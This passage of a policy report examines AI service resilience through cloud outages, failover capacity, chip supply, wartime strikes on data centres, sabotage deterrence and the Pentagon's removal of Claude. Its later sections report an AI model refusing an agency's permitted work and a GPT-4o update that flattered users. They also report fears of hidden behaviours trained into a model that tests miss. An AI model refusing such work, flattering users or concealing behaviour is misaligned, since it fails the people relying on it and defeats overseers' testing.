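times its normal load. With 14% of the servers missing, that is 1.16 times the normal load. It is twice the normal load when half are missing and five times when 80% are, so the failure speeds up as it spreads. In less than two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. (Lamanna's figure appears to cover the whole fleet, while El Cronista's summary of the company's report applies it to North America.)

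Microsoft divides its gateways into separate units to keep a failure in one from reaching the others. This isolation also failed, because of a different problem, and the overload spread from region to region. That seems the most worrying part of the account for anyone relying on a second region as a backup.

Recovery took about a day. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* gives the period of active impact as 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were little help because the faulty code was months old and ran everywhere. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the repair, restart it again and put it back. Servers that returned too early were overloaded by waiting requests and hung again.

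The outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*. Some cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion, though such figures depend heavily on how much of the delayed work people later catch up on. No email was permanently lost. Even where the models themselves were running, OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants could not reliably search a user's mail or calendar, because the software that connects them to Microsoft 365 returned errors.

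There is some reason to doubt the prediction in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that similar outages should not recur if Microsoft completes its planned repairs, which include smaller failure zones and a different way of distributing traffic. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration disabled many machines in Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network that delivers web content. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that the load shifted to the remaining machines and slowed regions that the fault had not touched. The details differed from the Outlook outage, but this one also spread when load shifted between machines, after a software bug had disabled the protection. Ayub notes that some of the improvements Microsoft promised after November 2026 run into 2027 or have no firm deadline.

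Automatic failover is still worth having. It handles routine faults that users never hear about, and in November it helped Microsoft restore Teams well before email. But these outages undermine the assumption that a backup fails independently of the main system. Microsoft's spare servers ran the same faulty code as the ones they replaced.

### What user reports show about AI outages

The AWS and Microsoft failures were not failures of AI services. The best-known figures on AI service failures come from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. Ookla analysed American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and counted the days of major disruption for four AI services. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51,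 Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

These figures do not show that AI services became eight times less reliable, or that Claude was twenty times worse than ChatGPT. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), a day counts if a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports over the whole period. This works well for a service with a steady number of users, but Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the study, so its median for the whole period must be low. InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026) gives Claude's median as 285 reports a day for July 2025 and 2,830 for March 2026. If the median for the whole period was close to the July figure, a day needed about 2,850 reports to count, only slightly more than Claude received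 on a typical day in March 2026.

Most of the rise disappears when the fastest-growing services are excluded. Gemini had no major disruption days in early 2025, and Claude had too few reports to have had many, so ChatGPT and Copilot probably accounted for nearly all six in that quarter. A year later, those two had five combined. ChatGPT's median daily reports also fell, from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026.

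Still, growth can't explain Claude's worst day, 15 April 2026, which brought 46,676 reports, more than sixteen times its March median. User reports are a good way to detect such failures, and they don't depend on what a provider chooses to put on its own status page. They also allow a rough comparison between layers. The AWS outage of October 2025 produced 315,342 American reports, according to NoCode.tech, compared with 67,567 for ChatGPT on its worst day.

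User reports on sites such as Downdetector reveal little about what caused an outage. OpenAI traced one incident in June 2025 to an operating-system update on servers with graphics processors, and another in February 2026 to a configuration change, but to users both looked like ChatGPT not working. Reports also can't show whether outages that happen together share a cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping problems on 3 September 2026, and their providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. User reports can also miss failed calls that software makes to a model automatically, and they leave out wrong answers that nobody notices.

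Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, argues that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because a customer takes on the AI provider's risks as well as the cloud's. A service that depends on both fails if either one fails, so his argument would hold whatever the report counts had been.

### When failover finds no free machines

Ookla links Claude's disruptions to pressure on capacity, rising use, new model releases and the handling of usage limits, without singling out one cause. A service already short of machines has few to spare when a data centre fails.

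The amount of spare capacity that failover needs is easy to work out. Suppose a provider runs a model at $k$ sites of equal size, and each site is busy for a share $u$ of its capacity. If one site fails, the others can take over all its work only if

$$u \le \frac{k-1}{k}$$

With two sites, each can run at no more than 50% of capacity. The last column of the table shows what happens if the provider ignores this limit and runs every site at 90%.

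| Number of sites | Highest load that survives the loss of one | Share of requests the rest can serve if all ran at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 100% |

The rule applies to any kind of computing, but following it costs more for AI. A single leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand has exceeded providers' supply for several years, so keeping a chip idle means turning customers away. Ordinary servers are cheaper and more plentiful, and a cloud company can lend the same spare ones to many customers, but a large model runs far too slowly on ordinary processors to serve many users. Even an idle AI chip can't be used immediately. It needs enough memory for its part of the model, and the provider must first load the weights onto it, which can take minutes.

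Customers can also compete for the same backup machines. A benefits office might test its failover plan on a quiet Sunday, find free machines in a second region and conclude that the plan works. In a real regional failure, thousands of other customers will ask for those machines at the same time. The office can avoid this by paying to reserve capacity in the second region all year, which may be worth the cost for an ambulance control room but probably isn't for a tool that drafts letters.

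When computing power runs short, providers can limit how much each customer uses or switch to a smaller model that needs fewer chips. Many also train models, and training can usually wait, so they could pause it and use the chips to answer requests. It is hard to judge from outside how much this would help in an emergency, since a training site may lack the software and network connections for serving users. A failure at three in the morning also leaves far more machines free than one at the daily peak, which is when Microsoft's gateways failed.

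A lack of spare capacity can turn a short local fault into a longer and wider one. The shortage begins as soon as traffic moves from the failed site to other sites. If the only remedy is more hardware, the shortage lasts until the failed site comes back online or new chips arrive.

### If the supply of new chips stopped

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, largely in Taiwan. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power failure there could halt most of the world's production. AI services could keep running for as long as the existing chips last, because a chip already installed in a data centre in Virginia, for example, doesn't need anything from Taiwan to go on working.

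The first effect would be that providers could no longer add or replace machines once they had received the servers already in transit and used up their stocks. If 5% of chips failed each year (an illustrative figure), a provider would still have 95% of its chips after one year and about 86% after three.

That decline would be slow and manageable for a service with constant demand, but demand for AI services has not been constant. A provider that uses 70% of its capacity, and whose demand grows by 5% a month, would run out in a little under seven months if it got no new chips and 5% of its old ones failed each year. Well before that, it would lose the ability to maintain full service after a site failure. With three equal sites, it would lack that ability from the start, because the limit in the table is 67%. Better software might postpone the shortage, since engineers regularly find ways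 to get more answers out of the same chip. Higher prices would also reduce demand, first among users who could not pay, which might well include public bodies with fixed budgets.

A government can restrict the supply of chips even when no factory is damaged. Ayub notes that new American licensing rules cover specified advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, among other places. An operator there that could not get a licence would be affected much as if production had halted, but its competitors elsewhere would keep growing.

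Recovery would be slow. A leading chip spends several months in production before anyone can install it in a server, so even a factory that reopened undamaged would not relieve the shortage at once. If the factories were gone, building new ones would take years. In the meantime, an AI provider that lost chips in a fire like the one in Daejeon could replace them only by taking chips from another use.

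## Are large data centres a refuge or a target in wartime?

In 2022 Ukraine copied government data to data centres abroad, including some run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), to protect it from Russian missiles. In 2026 Iranian drones hit AWS buildings in the Gulf, and some customers permanently lost data. The main difference was location. Ukraine's copies were in countries that Russia did not attack, while the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran, which was at war with the United States.

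### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

AWS has one cloud region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with three availability zones, and another in Bahrain. On 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes on Iran set off a regional war, AWS announced that "objects" had struck a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators while they fought the fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

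The next day AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting did further harm. Two of the three UAE zones and one zone in Bahrain went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Customers had trouble with virtual machines, storage and databases, and with the management console, which many would have needed to move their work elsewhere.

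AWS first estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connections, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*. By the end of April, it was warning that restoration would take several months and had stopped billing customers in its UAE and Bahrain regions, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. In Bahrain, AWS had advised customers to leave the region after the first zone failed, and most did so before disruption in a second zone took the whole region offline in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

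On 15 September AWS said that it cannot restore data that customers kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones, according to two updates quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It is still working on the other two UAE zones. Only two zones went down in March, and AWS did not explain in the updates what happened to the third. Most customers had already set up again in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS has not said how many others there are or how much data they lost.

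Iran's account of the strikes overlaps with Amazon's only in part.

| 2026 | What AWS reported | What Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed |
|---|---|---|
| March | Direct hits on two UAE sites; damage to one in Bahrain from a drone nearby | They chose the Bahrain site because AWS runs US military work there |
| April | Disruption in a second Bahrain zone; the region is offline | They had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain centre, in retaliation for assassinations |
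| July | No confirmation of a new strike | Cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain |

China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports the April claim, which fits the timing of the second zone's failure. Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports the July claim, which is harder to believe because the Guards had already said once that they had destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain. Even if missiles did land in July, they hit a region that had been offline for three months.

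Apps and phone services at several UAE banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, also failed on and off around the time of the March strikes. Tom's Hardware attributes these failures, and disruptions at the delivery platform Careem and two payment firms, to the AWS outage. The National wrote in the same week that the cause of the banks' problems was not known. Reuters has since reported, citing one unnamed person, that the AWS outages affected some banking operations. AWS's failure probably contributed to the banks' problems, but nobody has shown by how much.

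### Does military use make a data centre a target?

Iran's stated reasons changed over time. In March, the Fars news agency wrote that the aim in Bahrain was to identify the role of data centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In July, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the Guards presented their attack as revenge for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction.

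The first reason has some basis. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. Whether any of that work ran in Bahrain or was affected by the strikes is unknown, and AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, but contractors' data at the damaged sites may have been affected.

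Under the law of war, an object can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A hospital whose records sit in the same building as an army's planning software therefore shares some of the army's risk, probably without knowing it. Joshua Marcuse proposes moving military AI into ordinary commercial data centres because government-only sites are easier to target, and this shared risk counts against his proposal. He may be right that an enemy would struggle to find the military work among hundreds of commercial buildings, but an enemy that considers the whole company hostile does not need to find it. In late March the Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western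 firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

### Why three zones were not enough

AWS separates its zones by up to 60 miles. The company's guide *Availability Zones* lists the dangers that should not affect two zones at once: failures of power or water, cut cables, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. These are accidents and natural disasters, and against them the design is very good. If each of three zones is out of service on a share $p$ of days, and the zones fail independently, then the share of days on which at least two are out is

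$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p$ = 0.1%, this comes to about three in a million, or one day in roughly 900 years. The UAE region lost two zones on the same day.

The formula fails here because it squares $p$, which is justified only if losing one zone makes losing another no more likely. An enemy who has just hit one zone evidently has a reason to attack the company and weapons that can reach it. If the chance of losing a second zone is then one in two instead of one in a thousand, having that second zone only halves the risk of losing everything, instead of cutting it a thousandfold as it would if the losses were independent. The same war can cause the loss of both zones, and 60 miles between them makes little difference to a drone that has already crossed the Gulf. AWS said of Bahrain that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

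AWS keeps its zones fairly close together because many customers want every change to a record to reach two zones before the system confirms it, so that neither copy is ever out of date. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 100 km through optical fibre and back. The round trip from Dubai to Frankfurt takes nearly 50 milliseconds, and a busy database that waited that long for each change would slow down badly. Peter DeSantis, who ran AWS's infrastructure, spoke in 2020 of a "Goldilocks zone" for these distances and criticised Google and Microsoft for not guaranteeing enough of a gap between their sites, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*.

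For the same reason, a copy in another region is usually seconds or minutes out of date. A bank that had to switch to that copy might lose its last few transactions, a small loss compared with what some customers in Bahrain suffered.

### Rules that keep data at home

Some customers may not have been allowed to keep a copy abroad. Many countries require banks, hospitals or public bodies to store certain data on their own territory, so that foreign courts and companies have less power over it. An organisation under such a rule can spread its data over all the zones in its country, or over two providers, and still have every copy within range of the same missiles. This is hardest to avoid in a small country such as Bahrain, whose main island is about 50 km long.

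Governments can waive these rules. The UAE let some organisations move data abroad despite its strict requirements, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). But a waiver granted after the first strike may come too late, because the organisation must then copy its data out of a damaged region through overloaded tools. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first zone's failure and the second's, but they could not have known in advance how long they would have.

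One proposed compromise is a "digital embassy", a set of servers in another country that remains under the law of the state that owns the data. Estonia signed an agreement for one with Luxembourg in 2017. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that Gulf customers have begun to ask about this since the strikes. He adds that the arrangement is complex and that banks and some other customers would need approval from regulators. Oracle has an interest in selling it, since purely local competitors have no sites abroad to offer. The choice of host also matters. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract foreign customers' data on similar terms, but a country that had used the AWS region in Bahrain as a refuge would have had to find another in March 2026.

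### What Ukraine moved, and what it saved

Until shortly before the Russian invasion of 24 February 2022, Ukrainian law barred state data from public clouds, so the government ran on servers inside the country, many in government buildings. Microsoft's report *Defending Ukraine* (2022) recounts that parliament amended the law on 17 February, one week before the invasion. On 12 March the cabinet also allowed ministries to keep state registers and backup copies in foreign data centres under martial law, and the central bank gave banks similar permission that month.

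Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022) describes how the company helped move Ukrainian data out of the country. On the day of the invasion, its staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London and listed the most important data. Amazon then sent rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine, where officials loaded them with data to be carried abroad. The data included population registers, land ownership records and tax records, as well as data from universities and companies. In 2022 Amazon put the total at about 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its operations from about 3,500 servers in Ukraine to Amazon's cloud in under 45 days.

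Microsoft reports that one of Russia's early cruise missiles hit a government data centre, and it credits the move with keeping civil and military administration running. Both companies provided the clouds, so they have reason to praise them. Neither has published a list of records that survived only because of a foreign copy, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the government, PrivatBank and the registers kept working through years of bombardment, and they probably could not have relied on buildings Russia knew about and could hit.

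Moving services abroad did not protect Ukraine from every risk. A service that runs abroad is useless without a network connection, and Ukraine was fortunate to have many land cables to its western neighbours. Services and data held abroad were also still exposed to hackers. In December 2024 an attack on the justice ministry's registers halted property sales and marriage registrations for weeks, and a pro-Russian group claimed to have also deleted a backup in Poland. The ministry restored the registers, so at least one good copy must have been out of the attackers' reach.

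Ukraine's data was safe from missiles mostly because it was stored in other countries. A Russian strike on a data centre in Germany or Ireland would have widened the war, probably to include NATO, and reinforced walls can't provide that kind of protection. However, the presence of American forces in the UAE and Bahrain did not deter Iran from attacking those countries. When a state chooses where to keep a backup, it helps to ask which countries its likely enemies would hesitate to attack.

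### What changes when the system is an AI model

An AI model is much easier to move abroad than a state archive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. Sending that abroad takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. At the faster speed, the 10 petabytes from Ukraine would have taken three months. A model with copies in several countries would probably survive a strike on any one site, but its customers' documents and case records might not.

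The harder problem is running the copy. Ukraine's registers could move onto ordinary servers, but spare AI chips are scarce even in peacetime. A provider that wants to survive the loss of any $m$ of its $k$ equal sites, instead of just one, can keep each site busy for at most this share of its capacity:

$$u \le \frac{k-m}{k}$$

To withstand the loss of two sites, as happened in the UAE, a provider with three sites would have to leave two thirds of its chips idle, which providers seem unlikely to pay for. A provider with ten sites could keep 80% of its chips busy, but it would run short of capacity if an enemy disabled more than two sites.

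However, a government does not need to preserve access for everyone. A single server with eight leading chips has enough memory for a one-terabyte model, so a state could keep one working copy abroad for several hundred thousand dollars. That copy could serve only a small number of people at a time, perhaps a small country's ambulance dispatchers but not all its civil servants. The state would also need the right to hold the model's weights. Each additional copy would give thieves another opportunity to steal the weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

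Replacing destroyed chips may also require a foreign government's consent. The UAE's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies or Washington decides otherwise, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). If a strike destroyed their chips after that date, they might have to wait for a licence as well as for delivery of replacements.

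The largest AI sites are also easy to find. "They're on Google Maps," Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told EnterpriseAM. The UAE had planned a 26 sq km campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. It is now considering a network of smaller sites across the country, although the first gigawatt, already under construction, would stay where it is. If the same capacity were split equally among ten sites, destroying two would remove a fifth of it. Other ideas include building underground, blast-resistant concrete and missile interceptors, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Nets and jamming equipment against drones are cheaper. Dispersal makes air defence more expensive, because ten sites need ten sets of defences. Winter-Levy, who opposed American AI projects in the Gulf before the war, thinks the expense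 makes the economics much less certain.

So far, work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages, though insurance has become much more expensive.

### Would rivals sabotage each other's AI projects?

Iran attacked data centres during a war, mostly in retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason a state might attack one even in peacetime. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

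Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might gain a decisive military advantage. If that state lost control of the system, everybody would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or goes wrong, and they will not simply wait for the result. They can also stop it, because the leading projects depend on large, visible data centres. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the site. Since each state knows this, none should dare to race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading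 powers.

Critics have questioned whether a state could tell when to act, because no event as clear as a missile launch marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. This is one of the main objections in Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more sympathetic to deterrence by sabotage, but argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would have to draw their red lines early, because the last steps could go too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked with unclear red lines, and that uncertainty about a rival's limits can encourage caution.

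Sabotage might also achieve too little. Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it. A state that lost an AI data centre would still have its researchers and probably a copy of the model's weights, and it might spread its next project across several sites or build it underground. But destroying tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips would cause a longer delay than Stuxnet did, and a year's delay might be enough in a close race.

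The threat may also lack credibility, because an open strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that the nuclear analogy holds and worry about how stable such a standoff would be. This lack of credibility seems the strongest objection to the upper end of the scale, but it has less force against covert tampering, which a state can deny.

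The Gulf strikes settle little of this, because the war had already started, the buildings stood in third countries, and Iran never claimed to be stopping a race to superintelligence. They do show that a state will bomb a large American company's data centres and can disable them for months.

The sabotage argument matters for public services even if superintelligence never arrives, because a rival only has to believe that it might. A company may train its next model in the same building that it uses to serve a hospital or a tax office. An attack meant to delay the training would then also cut off the service. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest putting such data centres far from cities, which would spare city residents. But distant users would still lose the service unless the provider ran it from a different site.

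## What happens when a model is withdrawn from its users?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic began cutting off every customer from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US government order. Its other models stayed available, so its servers were evidently working.

Users can also lose a model without a government order. A supplier and a customer can fall out over the terms of a contract, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did earlier in the same year. Sometimes a developer withdraws a model because it behaves badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Developers also regularly retire old models, because each one they keep available uses chips that could run a newer one. Business customers usually get months of notice,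 but ChatGPT users got none in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o as it launched GPT-5. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users after complaints.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is unusually well documented, because it led to two court cases.

### How Claude came to be alone on classified networks

Anthropic says it began working on the government's classified networks in June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to do so. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what followed. From March 2025, defence department staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. The department's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department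 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In early March 2026, Claude was still the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Its approvals did not grant exclusivity; it was the only one mainly because Anthropic had been first to get through a slow process. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn compares Claude's role there to a chatbot's. It sat on top of existing software and turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence, but it had no connection to weapons.

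Anthropic's terms for defence work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department worked under those terms for about two years. The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

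On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without restrictions. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

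### When the designation took effect

News reports date the designation to different days between 27 February and 5 March because the government acted in several steps. Lin's ruling establishes the order of those steps.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation on social media |
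| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the letter, dated the day before |
| 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days |

The formal designation therefore dates from 3 March. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces an appeals court order that uses the same date. The 180-day deadline, counted from the order of 5 March, falls on 1 September. According to CTV News, no American company had publicly received this designation before. Negotiations had not quite ended by 4 March, when Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

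Trump's post allowed six months for departments like Hegseth's, but many civilian agencies cut off access within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. On 2 March, three days after the post, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an agency would have this information before it has to disable a tool. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. This stopped the teams' work even though they may well have been able to manage without Claude.

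The civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly, which suggests that few of them depended deeply on it. But this is weak evidence, because the documents show how quickly the agencies could block a website and don't cover how their work went afterwards.

### Is a supplier's refusal a security risk?

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later added that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said the department would have to call it in real time for permission for an exception to its limits. An officer in the middle of an attack might not have time for that call. Joel Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America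 First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

Anthropic defended its limits mostly on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out autonomous attacks, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's operational expertise. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In a statement after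 the designation, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

The evidence supports Anthropic's position that it could not switch Claude off in mid-operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department or its contractor has installed it. Anthropic also cannot see what users type. By the summer, the government had shifted to the concern that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future version before delivering it. That concern is harder to dismiss because, although the department tests each new version before approving it, tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

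A model can also refuse work without a deliberate plan to disrupt it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court later gave weight to such refusals and found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear deaths if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

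Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation made under a defence procurement law that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She saw no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, and concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, violating its right to free speech.

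On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public statements, had caused the ban. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

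Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Department of War may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

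The department's point about dependence seems right, whatever one thinks of the penalty. A customer that can't do without a product is exposed to its supplier's refusals, even if the supplier means well. But the point applies to nearly every supplier. The National Law Review notes that the court's reasoning could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The point also applies to Anthropic's replacements. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the break, then added its own limits on surveillance after public criticism.

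How much a refusal matters depends largely on whether the customer has another model ready. With a second model already running on the classified networks, the department could have treated Anthropic's terms as an ordinary reason to buy elsewhere. Michael came close to saying this in September, when he called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake. (Whether having several suppliers is enough is a separate question.)

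### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

After the order, some staff went back to doing by hand what Claude had done for them. An official told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that colleagues were searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, which was widely used at the Pentagon. Others faced losing agents they had built to sift through data. Maven, the targeting software, contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and one person familiar with it said its maker, Palantir, would have to rebuild parts of it.

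Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied. One contractor expected recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but several people described delays. Some staff put off replacing Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

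The migration took longer than the order allowed but less time than Saunders estimated. Vincent reports that on 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all of Maven's. He expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. One possible explanation for the speed is that changing the model inside an approved system requires less review than replacing the whole system, which is the case Saunders had in mind. The department may also have hurried the approvals. Michael did not define the 90% figure, and the last tenth of a migration is often the hardest because people leave the awkward cases until the end.

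Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. But an IT contractor in the Reuters report called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both men had a stake, and the models changed a good deal in those months, so it is hard to tell whether the department ended up with better or worse tools.

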